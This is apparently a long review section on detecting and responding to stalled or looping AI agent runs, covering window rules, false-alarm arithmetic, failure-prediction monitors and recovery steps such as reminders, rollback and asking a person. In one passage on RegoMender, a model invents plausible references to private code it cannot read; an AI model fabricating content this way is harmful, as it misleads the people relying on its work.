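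Both actions in each training pair mattered. Qwen3-8B still had a loop rate of 37.7% when trained to imitate only the good actions, and 41.9% when the good action in each pair was replaced with a random one from the same history.

DeLoop-Mix is a version of Qwen3-8B trained with extra pairs from household and command-line tasks. Its success rate on CodeGym rose to 30.3%, with a loop rate of 10.1%. On the web research benchmark, its loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy. Transfer was weaker in the science laboratory, where it still looped in 83.5% of tasks and its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

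### Fewer loops or less work?

An agent that stops after one step can't loop, so some of the improvement could come from giving up sooner. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that can't tell which actions are new after compression, so each action it then takes has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. They show that if the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, it can average at most ε/δ actions after compression. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 2.5 actions. Unless the agent gets better at recognising repeats, it can reduce its loops only by taking fewer actions.

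DeLoop seems to reduce looping both by making the agent more likely to stop and answer and by making it loop less in runs of similar length. At points where the original agent had looped, training reduced Qwen3-8B's repeats from 15.6% to 6.0% of next actions. The share of actions that took the recorded way out of the loop stayed at about 20%, while the share that submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%.

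Stopping sooner often didn't lower the success rate. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered most quickly, it averaged 2.7 steps and solved 30.1%. The untrained agent solved the same percentage in 13 steps. But stronger training made the agent stop too early. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate dropped to 0.7%, but the agent averaged only 1.6 steps and its success rate fell to 19.3%. Choosing a model by loop rate alone would have favored this one, despite its lower success rate.

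### Does looping cause failure?

Looping runs failed more often than other runs for all six models for which Chen and colleagues report failure rates, with averages of 59.5% and 33.4%. Loops could cause failures by using up the 30 rounds that CodeGym allows, since every repeated call takes one. But a hard task could also cause both the looping and the failure, because an agent that doesn't know what to do takes more steps, has more chances to repeat itself, and is more likely to fail anyway. The comparison doesn't hold the task fixed. Studies that try to predict failure early in a run have the same problem.

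Repeated calls that returned something new are one sign that difficulty matters. These calls are not loops, but with the full history they were associated with twice the odds of failure, compared with 1.62 times for exact loops. There is no obvious reason a useful repeat would do more damage than a useless one, so both probably mark runs that were already long or difficult.

The training results offer a rough test of how much of the gap in failure rates looping could cause. If looping caused the whole gap, removing loops from a run should lower its chance of failure to that of a loop-free run. Training reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that looped by 51.2 percentage points, and its looping runs failed 17.2 points more often than its loop-free runs. Success should therefore have risen by 0.512 · 17.2 = 8.8 points, but it rose by only 0.8. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain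 of 7.1 points, and the actual gain was 7.2.

The match for the larger model is suggestive but weak evidence. It rests on one run of the trained model over 300 tasks, and the training may have helped in ways unrelated to loops. After Qwen3-8B was trained only on pairs from other environments, its success on CodeGym rose from 25.1% to 31.3%, while its loop rate only fell from 57.3% to 55.3%. Success also rose, to 29.3%, when the model's choice of words was made more random, although it looped more. These are also single runs, so the differences could partly be chance, but they show no sign that success depends on removing loops.

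Loops probably waste steps in every model and cause failures mainly when the model could have used those steps to finish. Qwen3-8B fails about two-thirds of its loop-free runs, so it may seldom have been able to solve the task even without the loop. Wasted steps hurt a stronger model more because it could more often have used them to finish.

A monitor can use repetition as a warning without settling this question, but a single repeat doesn't justify stopping a run. With compressed histories, an alarm at the first exact repeat would have flagged about two-thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, but 52% of the alarms would have been false because those runs went on to succeed. Waiting for several repeats would probably reduce false alarms, though Chen and colleagues don't report how the risk of failure changes with the number of repeats.

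## How is a slow run told apart from one that will fail?

The window rule can't distinguish a slow run from a stalled one until the slow run makes its next gain, so the rule's accuracy depends on the window length, *W*. An operator can choose *W* by measuring how long successful runs go between gains.

### Choosing the window

Suppose the agent with 12 failing tests has a 0.2 chance of fixing one at each step, whatever happened before. It fixes a test every five steps on average and takes about 60 steps to fix all 12. A window of 20 steps seems generous because it is four times the average gap. The chance of 20 steps in a row without a fix is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%.

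But the run has 12 gaps, and one long gap is enough to raise an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)¹², or about 13%. With 100 tests to fix, it is 69%.

| Window | False alarm in one gap | In a run with 12 gaps | In a run with 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 1.2% | 13% | 69% |
| 25 steps | 0.38% | 4.4% | 32% |
| 30 steps | 0.12% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 35 steps | 0.04% | 0.5% | 4% |

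A monitor's error rate has to be stated per run, because even a tiny error rate per window or per check can mean that most long runs trigger a false alarm.

Real gaps are less regular than this, because agents tend to fix the easy tests first. If the last test has a 5% chance of being fixed at each step, a 20-step window has a 36% chance of a false alarm in that gap alone, and 44% over the whole run.

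The operator can allow for this by using only the longest gap in each run:

1. Run the agent without the monitor on tasks like the ones it will face, and keep the traces of the successful runs.
2. In each trace, find the longest wait for a new low. Include the wait before the first low and the wait between the last low and the end.
3. Choose a *W* that is longer than this wait in, say, 95% of the runs.

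Each run contributes one number, so the remaining 5% is already a rate per run. The cap on these runs has to be high, because a low cap removes the slowest successes from the sample and makes the window too short.

A strict guarantee that a monitor will spare successful runs requires testing it on many of them. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that also applies here. If the monitor stops none of *n* successful runs that were not used to choose *W*, the operator can be 95% confident that it spares at least a fraction 0.05^(1/*n*) of all successful runs. Guaranteeing at this confidence level that it spares 95% of them therefore takes 59 successful test runs, 98% takes 149, and 99% takes 299.

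### Testing at every step

Any monitor that repeatedly checks a score has the same problem. An ordinary statistical test assumes a sample size fixed in advance and a single check of the result. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that checking after each new observation, and stopping as soon as the result seems significant, raises the false alarm rate above the test's stated rate.

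An e-process is a number that starts at 1 and can't grow on average while nothing is wrong. If nothing goes wrong, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the monitor checks it. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to agents, aiming to control the rate of false alarms over the whole run. A verifier scores each step, and the test combines the scores so far into a number that it compares with a threshold.

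Despite this guarantee, a test of this kind can be slow to detect a stall. In the simple example, suppose a stalled agent still has a 0.02 chance of fixing a test at each step. The e-process then multiplies its value by 0.98/0.8 = 1.225 after a step without a fix, and by 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 after a fix. An agent that fixes nothing from the start triggers an alarm at step 15. But if it fixes 11 tests at the usual pace and then stalls, the alarm comes 96 steps after the last fix, because the 11 fixes are strong evidence that the run is healthy.

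A 25-step window would raise the alarm after 25 steps, with a false-alarm rate of 4.4% per run. Resetting the e-process to 1 after each fix would make it raise the alarm sooner, but the 5% false-alarm limit would then apply to each fix instead of the whole run.

### Steps and clock time

When tool calls are long, a run can use up its time limit much faster than its step limit. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with a limit of 100 turns and a separate limit of two hours. Under those limits, a one-turn build that takes 30 minutes uses 1% of the turns and 25% of the time.

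A window of 20 minutes would raise a false alarm during that build. A window of 25 steps wouldn't, but if every step runs a 40-minute test suite, the alarm comes almost 17 hours after the last gain, and if a call hangs, the alarm never comes. When the model's provider responds slowly, every gap also gets longer in minutes, but not in steps.

The simplest approach is to count the agent's steps and give each tool its own deadline, based on how long that tool's successful calls take. If no step can last longer than *D* minutes, an alarm fires within *W* · *D* minutes of the last low.

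### False alarms against waiting

The best window depends on what happens after an alarm. Let *s* be the share of runs that stall, and let one false alarm cost as much as *L* steps. In the simple example, a successful run has about 12 · 0.8^*W* false alarms on average. The cost per run, in steps, is then roughly

*s* · *W* + (1 − *s*) · *L* · 12 · 0.8^*W*.

If 30% of runs stall and an alarm only triggers a quick check that takes as much work as five steps, the window that wastes the least work is about 15 steps. If the alarm instead restarts the run, wasting 60 steps, the best window is about 27 steps. Even if a false alarm wasted a hundred times as much work as that restart, the best window would be only about 47 steps. The window grows slowly because very long gaps are rare in this example. If an agent's successful runs sometimes contain very long gaps, the window needs to be much longer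 when false alarms waste a lot of work.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) measures both sides of this tradeoff for monitors that watch language models being trained. It used 100 training runs that failed and 200 healthy ones, and allowed about one false alarm per five healthy runs. Excluding a rule that partly relied on the definition of failure itself, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. It saved an average of 20% of the training budget on failed runs, but its false alarms cut off an average of 17% of the budget on healthy ones. Because there were twice as many healthy runs, the monitor cut off the equivalent of 34 full training budgets on healthy runs and saved only 20 on failed ones.

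### A robot monitor calibrated on successes

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stall monitor calibrated in this way for a simulated robot arm. The robot performs three separately trained skills in a row, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting the bowl in a cabinet. In the ten hardest sequences, the skills succeed 79% of the time on average when tested alone, but the robot completes all three only 7.6% of the time. Each skill has to start from the state the previous one left, such as an open drawer, and the robot often stalls.

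A small neural network estimates from the camera image how far the robot has got through the current skill. The monitor measures how fast this estimate has risen over the last eight samples and raises an alarm when the rate has been too low for three samples in a row. Another alarm, based on surprise, measured the difference between what a model of the world predicted and what the camera showed. It did worse than chance because a robot that isn't moving is very easy to predict.

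Wagh and colleagues set the threshold for "too flat" with conformal calibration, which picks a value that few successful demonstrations cross. The method guarantees that new successful runs will rarely cross it either, but only if they resemble the demonstrations. That condition fails here because the demonstrations start with the drawer closed, while many real attempts start with it open. The researchers therefore chose the final setting by testing it on recorded runs, where it caught 95% of stalls with 7% false alarms. If the 7% applies to each handover between skills, a sequence with two handovers would have about a 13.5% chance of a false alarm.

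The conditions changed much more on a real robot, where the monitor used an outside camera and a simpler rule. It caught 50% of failures with 26% false alarms, and its scores across 45 trials were not clearly better than chance. The camera often couldn't show whether the gripper had picked up the object.

### FailFast

The monitors described so far detect a problem only after progress stops. Others try to predict failure while the agent is still working, using patterns of failure learned from completed runs.

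*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FailFast, a language model that monitors agents as they repair real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. FailFast has 0.6 billion parameters, which makes it tiny compared with the agents it monitors. It reads the issue description, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. Its training data came from 11 runs on each issue.

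FailFast learned to predict the final outcome and to estimate, from the trace, the fraction of required tests that the code passed so far. The true fractions used in training came from replaying each run's commands and testing the code at intermediate points. The monitor also trained on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same issue at a similar stage.

The alarm combines the predicted outcome, the estimated progress and the number of steps taken. It needs several high scores to go off, and it can't do so in the first 20 of the 100 steps allowed. The researchers set the thresholds to catch as many failures as possible while stopping a fixed share of the runs that would have succeeded. With that share set at 5%, the monitor saved 14.6–20.4% of all tokens.

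| Agent's model | Failures caught | Tokens saved | Tokens saved using only the step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 15.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 27.2% | 14.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% | 16.0% | 12.0% |

The last column comes from a rule that doesn't read the trace. Failed runs tend to be longer, so stopping long runs gives more than half of the savings. FailFast improves on this mostly by stopping runs sooner.

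A 5% rate of false alarms also noticeably lowers the success rate. With Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor stopped 67 of 500 runs, 16 of which would have succeeded. The success rate fell from 66.6% to 63.4%, although the agent still used about 16% fewer tokens per solved issue. The researchers fitted the thresholds on the evaluation runs. A separate check gave nearly the same results, but neither result shows how well the thresholds would work on a different kind of task.

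### What RestartSmart carries into the retry

When FailFast stops a run, RestartSmart gives the same model a second attempt with a full budget. The new run starts without the earlier conversation, because the reasoning in it may have caused the first attempt to go wrong. The agent can still access the first attempt's changes to existing files. These are not applied at first, and they come with a note that they may be correct, incomplete or wrong. The agent can inspect, apply and remove them.

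After an alarm, RestartSmart waits for the agent's next edit and then for five steps without another before it copies the code, since the agent may be in the middle of a change when the alarm occurs. With Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% setting, 8.8% of the runs that FailFast stopped by mistake failed after a restart with this delay, compared with 18.8% when RestartSmart copied the code immediately.

At that setting, restarts raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% but used 43.8% more tokens than running without a monitor. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only to 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens. At 5%, FailFast saves tokens but stops too few runs for restarts to help much.

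### Probes inside the model

Ruan and colleagues look for signs of failure inside the agent's language model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe, which is a simple formula trained on past runs, turns this list into an estimated chance of failure.

Their monitor has a probe at each of the first six rounds and stops the run if any probe's score is above that round's threshold. The error rate has to be controlled for all the probes together, because their errors can add up. If two probes each let 98% of successful runs continue, the pair lets 98% continue when both would stop the same runs, but only 96% when they would stop different ones. The researchers therefore tested 46,656 combinations of settings and chose the one that saved the most tokens while letting the required share of successful runs finish.

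The tests used three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. When the monitor had to let 90% of successful runs continue, it saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of the generated tokens. At 95%, it saved between 13.6% and 45.0%.

The hidden states gave better predictions than simple features such as error messages and the number of tokens. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the online shop, the probes saved 41.6% of tokens at the 95% setting, compared with 9.9% for those features. When there were few successful examples, as with that model in a simulated household, the monitor stopped hardly any runs and saved only 1–4% of tokens, which is safer than stopping runs that would have succeeded.

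The method needs access to the model's internals, which API providers seldom offer. The experiments also covered only short tasks, with at most 20 rounds in the game and ten in the shop.

### StopLoss and the cost of monitoring

StopLoss reads only the step count and the last three actions with their observations. Liang and colleagues trained models with 7–8 billion parameters on windows from completed coding runs, labelling each window by the run's final outcome. StopLoss checks a new run at step 5 and every three steps after that. To set the threshold, the researchers took the highest score that each successful run reached and aimed to stop at most 5% of those runs. This is the same idea as choosing *W* from each run's longest gap.

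| Benchmark and agent's model | Successes kept | Failures caught | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

StopLoss used the same threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna on both benchmarks, but the share of successful runs it stopped rose from 1.0% on Verified to 27.8% on Pro. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs partly explain the rise, since they give a score more chances to cross the threshold. But the median successful run took 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, a difference of only one check. Like the robot, StopLoss was used in conditions its calibration hadn't covered, and most of the rise probably came from higher scores on Pro's less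 familiar tasks.

Liang and colleagues also work out when a monitor pays for itself. Let *g* be the fraction of the running cost that early stopping avoids, *m* the cost of monitoring as a fraction of the same total, and *r* the fraction of successful runs that the monitor stops. The cost per solved task changes by the factor

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*),

which is below 1 exactly when *g* > *m* + *r*.

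Large models are poor monitors here because of the term *m*. On Verified with GPT-5.6 Luna, all 425 runs cost $28.44. Checking them cost another $33.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.44 with StopLoss. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate monitor in the study, but on Verified its checks cost 44.9% as much as the runs and avoided only 16.0% of the running cost.

Stopping runs early can lower the cost per solved task but leave many solvable tasks unsolved. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. An operator with a long queue of similar tasks might accept that, but someone who needs those particular tasks done would not.

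### Hard tasks or failing runs?

A monitor can seem to predict failure when it has only recognised a hard task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software issues that an agent attempted ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor could ignore the runs and still seem to predict failure by giving every run of the first issue a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9.

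Across all 20 runs, this predictor has an AUROC of 0.90. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard issue and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are on the same issue and have the same score, so each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the failure is on the easy issue and the success is on the hard one, so the predictor ranks them wrongly. The total is 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100. But because the predictor gives every run on an issue the same score, it can't show whether a particular attempt is going wrong.

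The usual AUROC pools all runs and compares every success with every failure. In real benchmarks with hundreds of tasks, almost none of these pairs come from the same task. The share was less than 0.07% in the coding collections that the researchers examined. AUROC therefore shows almost nothing about whether a monitor can tell a good attempt from a bad one. To measure that, the researchers compared only successes and failures of the same model on the same task.

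| Predictor | AUROC, all runs pooled | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| The task's past failure rate, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Features of the trace after 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Features of the trace after 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Automata (a published monitor) after 1 turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval (a published monitor) before the agent acts | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

The first four rows come from runs by Llama-3 models, and the last row comes from runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B. Five steps into Qwen3-Coder's runs, EarlyEval's within-task figures were still only 0.45–0.52. Probes on the hidden states of two other models averaged 0.509 and 0.513.

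Failure became easier to detect as runs went on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task figure rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Failure was also easier to detect in weaker agents. Across 17 models, the figure was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Stronger agents may fail in ways that look more like their successes, which would make this kind of monitor less useful as models improve.

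*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* found a similar pattern in the reasons monitors gave for alarms on training runs, where judging a run by its configuration is much like judging an attempt by its task. Monitors cited the configuration in 77% of false alarms, compared with 50% of correct early alarms, for which they more often cited the shape of the curves.

### How far the criticism applies

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't directly test FailFast, StopLoss or Ruan and colleagues' probes. The published accuracy figures for StopLoss and the probes compare runs of different tasks, so they have the same weakness. FailFast should be less affected, because it was trained on pairs from the same issue and waits 20 steps before it can raise an alarm.

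The restart experiment allows a rough test of FailFast. A fresh attempt should succeed about as often as usual if the alarms flagged unlucky attempts at ordinary tasks, but should do little better than the stopped run would have done if they flagged hard tasks. The table is calculated from the counts that Wang, Lyu and colleagues report for restarts without the old code.

| Agent's model and false-alarm setting | Runs stopped | Would have succeeded if left alone | Succeeded after a fresh start |
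|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 10% | 167 | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 10% | 109 | 30% | 33% |
| Gemma4-31B, 10% | 109 | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 25% | 239 | 25% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 25% | 194 | 41% | 42% |
| Gemma4-31B, 25% | 203 | 38% | 41% |

Fresh starts did slightly better in every row, so the alarms carried some information about the particular attempt. But fresh starts still succeeded far less often than the models' usual rates of 48.2%, 66.6% and 62.2%, so FailFast mostly found hard tasks. The stricter setting, which stops only the runs with the clearest signs of failure, was better at finding bad attempts.

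Knowing that a task is hard is still useful for choosing which tasks to work on, rather than which runs to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate an operator with many tasks and a fixed number of tokens. With two million tokens, taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of 500, while favouring tasks that seemed easy and likely to use few tokens, judged partly by another model's results, solved 162. In a separate test on 250 tasks, stopping runs with a monitor after five turns did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to the policy that favoured easy tasks didn't help either.

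The researchers then simulated monitors of varying accuracy. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The real early monitors reached 0.50–0.55. These thresholds depend on having other tasks that can use the saved tokens. An operator with a single task can only choose between continuing the run and starting again.

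### Predicted failure and lack of progress

An alarm from the window rule describes what has already happened in the run, while a predicted failure is a guess based on how similar runs ended.

A failure predictor and a progress check can disagree. An agent may be fixing one test every four steps in a code base where most attempts fail. A predictor may flag that run for stopping at step 5, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Another agent may have good prospects on an easy task but be stuck waiting for a crashed server. A predictor may not flag its last three steps, and only the lack of a new low in remaining work shows the problem.

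Visible mistakes are also weak predictors of failure, because agents often recover from them. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from intermediate points in failed runs to measure their chance of success from each point. In 66% of cases, the chance of success didn't drop at the step that people or language models had marked as the first mistake. The newest model judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs in one case, and in all ten in another.

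A predictor also doesn't limit how long a run can last, since an agent whose steps always look promising never triggers an alarm. The window rule does, and it needs only a measure of progress and enough successful runs to choose *W*, not examples of failure. But it always waits the full *W* steps, and it doesn't stop an agent that is making steady progress towards a dead end.

The reason for an alarm also affects whether to restart the run. If the alarm was raised only because the task is hard, a new attempt will face the same difficulty and have to repeat the work already done, so continuing is usually better than restarting. The operator then has to decide whether the task is worth attempting at all, and could often have decided this before the run began. A stall on a task the agent usually completes is a much better reason to restart, because something has probably gone wrong in that particular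 attempt.

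## What should happen when the monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm doesn't show why a run has stalled, and the run might still succeed if left alone. It makes sense to start with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, and to interfere more only if the run stays stalled. The table lists the main responses from least to most disruptive.

| Response | Stall it suits | What it can't fix |
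|---|---|---|
| Remind the agent | The agent has finished, or hasn't noticed that it is repeating itself | The agent has no other idea |
| Refuse the repeated call | Exact repetition with the same result | Reworded calls, or a wrong approach |
| Make a new plan | Varied actions that lead nowhere | Damage the agent has already done |
| Return to an earlier state | The agent's own changes have made the task harder | Changes outside the saved files |
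| Use a stronger model | The task is too hard for the current model | Missing information or permission |
| Ask a person | Missing information, permission or judgment | A run that nobody is watching |
| Stop | More work isn't worth its cost | The task stays unfinished |

A monitor can use a single step count to trigger several responses. In the previous section's example, the best window was about 15 steps for a quick check and about 27 for a restart. A monitor could therefore send a reminder after 15 steps without a new low and restart the run after 27. The reminder can't delay the restart as long as it doesn't reset the count.

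A hung tool call needs separate treatment because the harness must cancel it before a reminder or a new plan can reach the model.

### Is the work already done?

The harness should first check whether the agent has finished without recognising it. *RADAgent* (Guo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter model to run a 16-stage genetics pipeline, which turns raw DNA readings from 476 crayfish into a small set of genetic markers. After each stage, an ordinary program checks the files on disk.

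Over 16 runs of the pipeline, the program's checks found valid output 15 times when the model hadn't reported success. In nine cases the model had reported a failure, and in the other six it had used up its 200 tool calls. Retrying those stages would have repeated finished work, and Guo and colleagues estimate that the checks saved 4.6 hours of computing. But the checks test only basic properties, such as whether a file exists and contains any records, and they caught only 39 of 87 artificial faults.

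### Reminding the agent

RADAgent also watches for identical tool calls. When it finds them, it tells the model to stop using tools and write its final report. This reminder ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, but only eight of those 12 stages succeeded. In the stage that assembles the readings into a catalogue, the reminder ended all three loops, but the stage failed each time.

These figures lack a baseline from the same model running without reminders. Guo and colleagues ran a controlled test, but they replaced the model with a script written to loop until it received a reminder. The test therefore shows that the harness delivers the reminder, but not how a real model responds to it.

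*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* gives the wording of two reminders. If the model makes the same failing call five times in a row, the harness reminds the model to read the error, then try a different command or reconsider its plan. If the calls repeat without failing, the harness reminds the model that it already has the result and should move on. The second reminder would be wrong for an agent that is checking on a remote job.

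The harness sends one reminder for each series of identical calls. It ends the run after eight identical failures but sets no limit on identical successful calls, so an agent that ignored the reminder could repeat one until it reached the cap of 300 steps. The study used these same rules in all 176 settings, so its results don't show whether the reminders help.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested reminders together with other harness features. The harness shortens old tool results as the model's input fills up, prevents a few predictable command errors, and responds when it detects repeated failures or repeated reading without an edit. In one run, the model repeated an earlier call without having edited any source code, so the harness told it to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

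With input limited to 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 72 of 169 tasks with the package and 43 without it. The reminders probably contributed little to this gain, since the harness shortened old results in 140 of the 169 runs but responded to a stall in only 31. With a limit of 262,144 tokens, the model solved 101 of the same tasks with the package and 102 without it. If the reminders rescued many runs on their own, the package should have helped at the larger limit too.

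One result on FeatureBench, a benchmark of larger programming tasks, suggests the opposite. The average share of required tests that the model repaired rose from 23.9% to 30.7% even with the larger input, although it completed five tasks either way. Lewis proposes an experiment that would settle the question by varying only whether the harness delivers its response.

The DeLoop experiments did test reminders separately, and Qwen3-8B looped about as often with them as without. Reminders may work better on an agent that has finished than on one that needs a new idea. More specific advice might work better, since Luo and colleagues' agents were less accurate without trap detection and the advice that followed it.

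### Refusing the repeated call

Blocking duplicate calls barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate in the DeLoop experiments because the model kept generating them. Blocking seems to help more when the harness can select another action.

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) tested this with Jev, a fast, cheap model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing its reasoning. The monitor records each action along with the visible state, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. If Jev has already taken an action twice in the same state, the harness intercepts the third attempt before it runs.

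The researchers compared several ways to choose the next action. One takes the action that Jev scored next highest, and another removes the repeated action from the list and queries Jev again. Their own method, LoopRoute, lets a language model choose up to two actions before returning control to Jev. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The last two rows are averages over seven language models.

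| Who chooses the action | Household tasks | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, with no intervention | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with its next-best action after a repeat | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, asked again after a repeat | 82.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with a language model's help after a repeat | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| A language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

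This experiment isolates the effect of the response unusually well because every version with Jev gets the same information about the task, and the three interventions use the same test for repetition. Taking the next-best action achieved between 38% and 53% of LoopRoute's improvement without using a language model, and was slightly cheaper than leaving Jev alone.

An agent that writes its own commands has no ranked list of alternatives to try when a call is refused, which may be why refusing calls helped Qwen3-8B so little.

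### Making a new plan

An agent that tries many different actions without making progress may need a different approach. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that returns to planning when it stalls. In this system, an agent called the Orchestrator directs four others, which browse the web, read files, and write and run code.

The Orchestrator keeps a record of known facts, guesses and the current plan. Before each action, it checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether the team is making progress, and it decides which agent should act next and what that agent should do. If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. In the experiments, the team could continue while the counter was at most 2.

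Once the counter passes 2, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. It then updates the facts and guesses, revises the plan, and makes all the agents clear their conversations. Like a window, the counter gives the team time to recover from small mistakes on its own. But a model decides whether the team is making progress, so the counter is subject to the same errors as other model judgments.

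Clearing the conversations removes reasoning that may have misled the agents, but it can also remove the record of what they have tried. Chen and colleagues found that a model was far more likely to repeat a call when that record was missing. The new plan should therefore list the failed attempts and their results.

Magentic-One solved 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that need tools, and 32.8% of those in WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. These scores are for the whole system, so they don't measure how much replanning helped.

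### Returning to an earlier state

A new plan doesn't help much if the agent's own edits have made the task harder. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by undoing the edits. It repairs faulty rules written in Rego, a language organisations use to control, for example, which changes to a cloud system are allowed.

After each attempt, RegoMender checks the code and records the type and number of errors. If both stay the same for five rounds in a row, it restores the code from before the stalled attempts. An agent then reviews the earlier diagnoses, considers why they failed and writes a new one. The repair can take at most 30 rounds.

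RegoMender repaired 77.9% of 1,159 real faults with rollback and 66.4% without it. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that rollback helps. However, a new diagnosis normally follows each rollback, so part of the 11.5-point gain may come from the diagnosis.

The stall test counts any change in the type or number of errors as progress, even a rise from three errors to four. An agent that alternated between three and four errors would therefore never trigger a rollback, and only the 30-round cap would stop it.

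Requiring the number of errors to reach a new low would fix that but cause another problem, because repairs often reveal further faults. In one example, the code couldn't be parsed, and successive repairs revealed a reference to a module that had moved, a comparison between the wrong types of data, and a missing security rule. Fixing a fault revealed a new type of error in 698 of 1,159 cases. The ordered pair (number of checks still to pass, number of errors) would handle both problems.

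A rollback restores only what the harness has saved. If the agent has sent an email or changed a database on another machine, its restored files may no longer match what it did there. A rollback also discards any useful parts of the abandoned work, so RestartSmart keeps the old changes available to the new attempt.

### Passing the task to a stronger model

Sometimes the model can't find the next step. In one of LoopRoute's household tasks, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. When it tried to examine the microwave a third time in the same state, the language model took over, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then completed the task at step 34, whereas without help it reached the limit of 100 steps.

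Brief help of this kind can save a lot of money. GPT-6 Astra solved every household task whether it chose every action, at an average of $0.46 per task, or only helped Jev, at $0.05. The saving depends on the price of the stronger model. On map reading, Qwen3.8-Flash cost less and solved slightly more tasks when it did the whole task than when it helped Jev.

In all three settings, the language models could solve nearly all the tasks alone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the stronger model also struggles. LoopRoute solved 10 percentage points fewer of the cooking tasks than the language models did alone. Some cooking actions can't be reversed, so Jev had probably spoiled some of the meals before it repeated itself. A monitor that reacts to repetition acts too late to prevent such mistakes.

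*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small classifier reads the agent's latest reasoning and actions at every step. If it predicts that the agent is stuck, a larger model chooses the next action. A second classifier looks for moments when the agent seems to have completed part of the task, and the larger model then checks the work. This is meant to catch an agent that is moving steadily towards the wrong result, which a check for repetition would miss.

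The combined system succeeded about as often as the larger model did when used throughout, at up to 74.6% lower cost. The saving reflects both classifiers, so it doesn't measure the response to stalls alone.

### Asking a person

No model can supply a password it doesn't have or decide how much of the user's money to spend. Zhang and colleagues found that some repairs failed because the code relied on private modules that RegoMender couldn't read. The model invented plausible references, and the system got stuck in a loop of failed attempts. Someone with access to the modules could have ended the loop, but another rollback would only have led to more guesses.

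A useful request for help includes the best result so far, what the agent has tried and the one thing it needs. "The tests need the password for the staging database" is much easier to answer than "I'm stuck". The harness should pause the window while it waits for an answer. It should also set a separate deadline for the answer, with a default for when the deadline passes, so that the run doesn't stall again while waiting.

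RegoMender, RADAgent and LoopRoute all had no person to ask, so their results don't show how many stalls a person would resolve. Interruptions also take people's time, which an operator can count as a harm of false alarms when choosing the window.

### When recovery never ends

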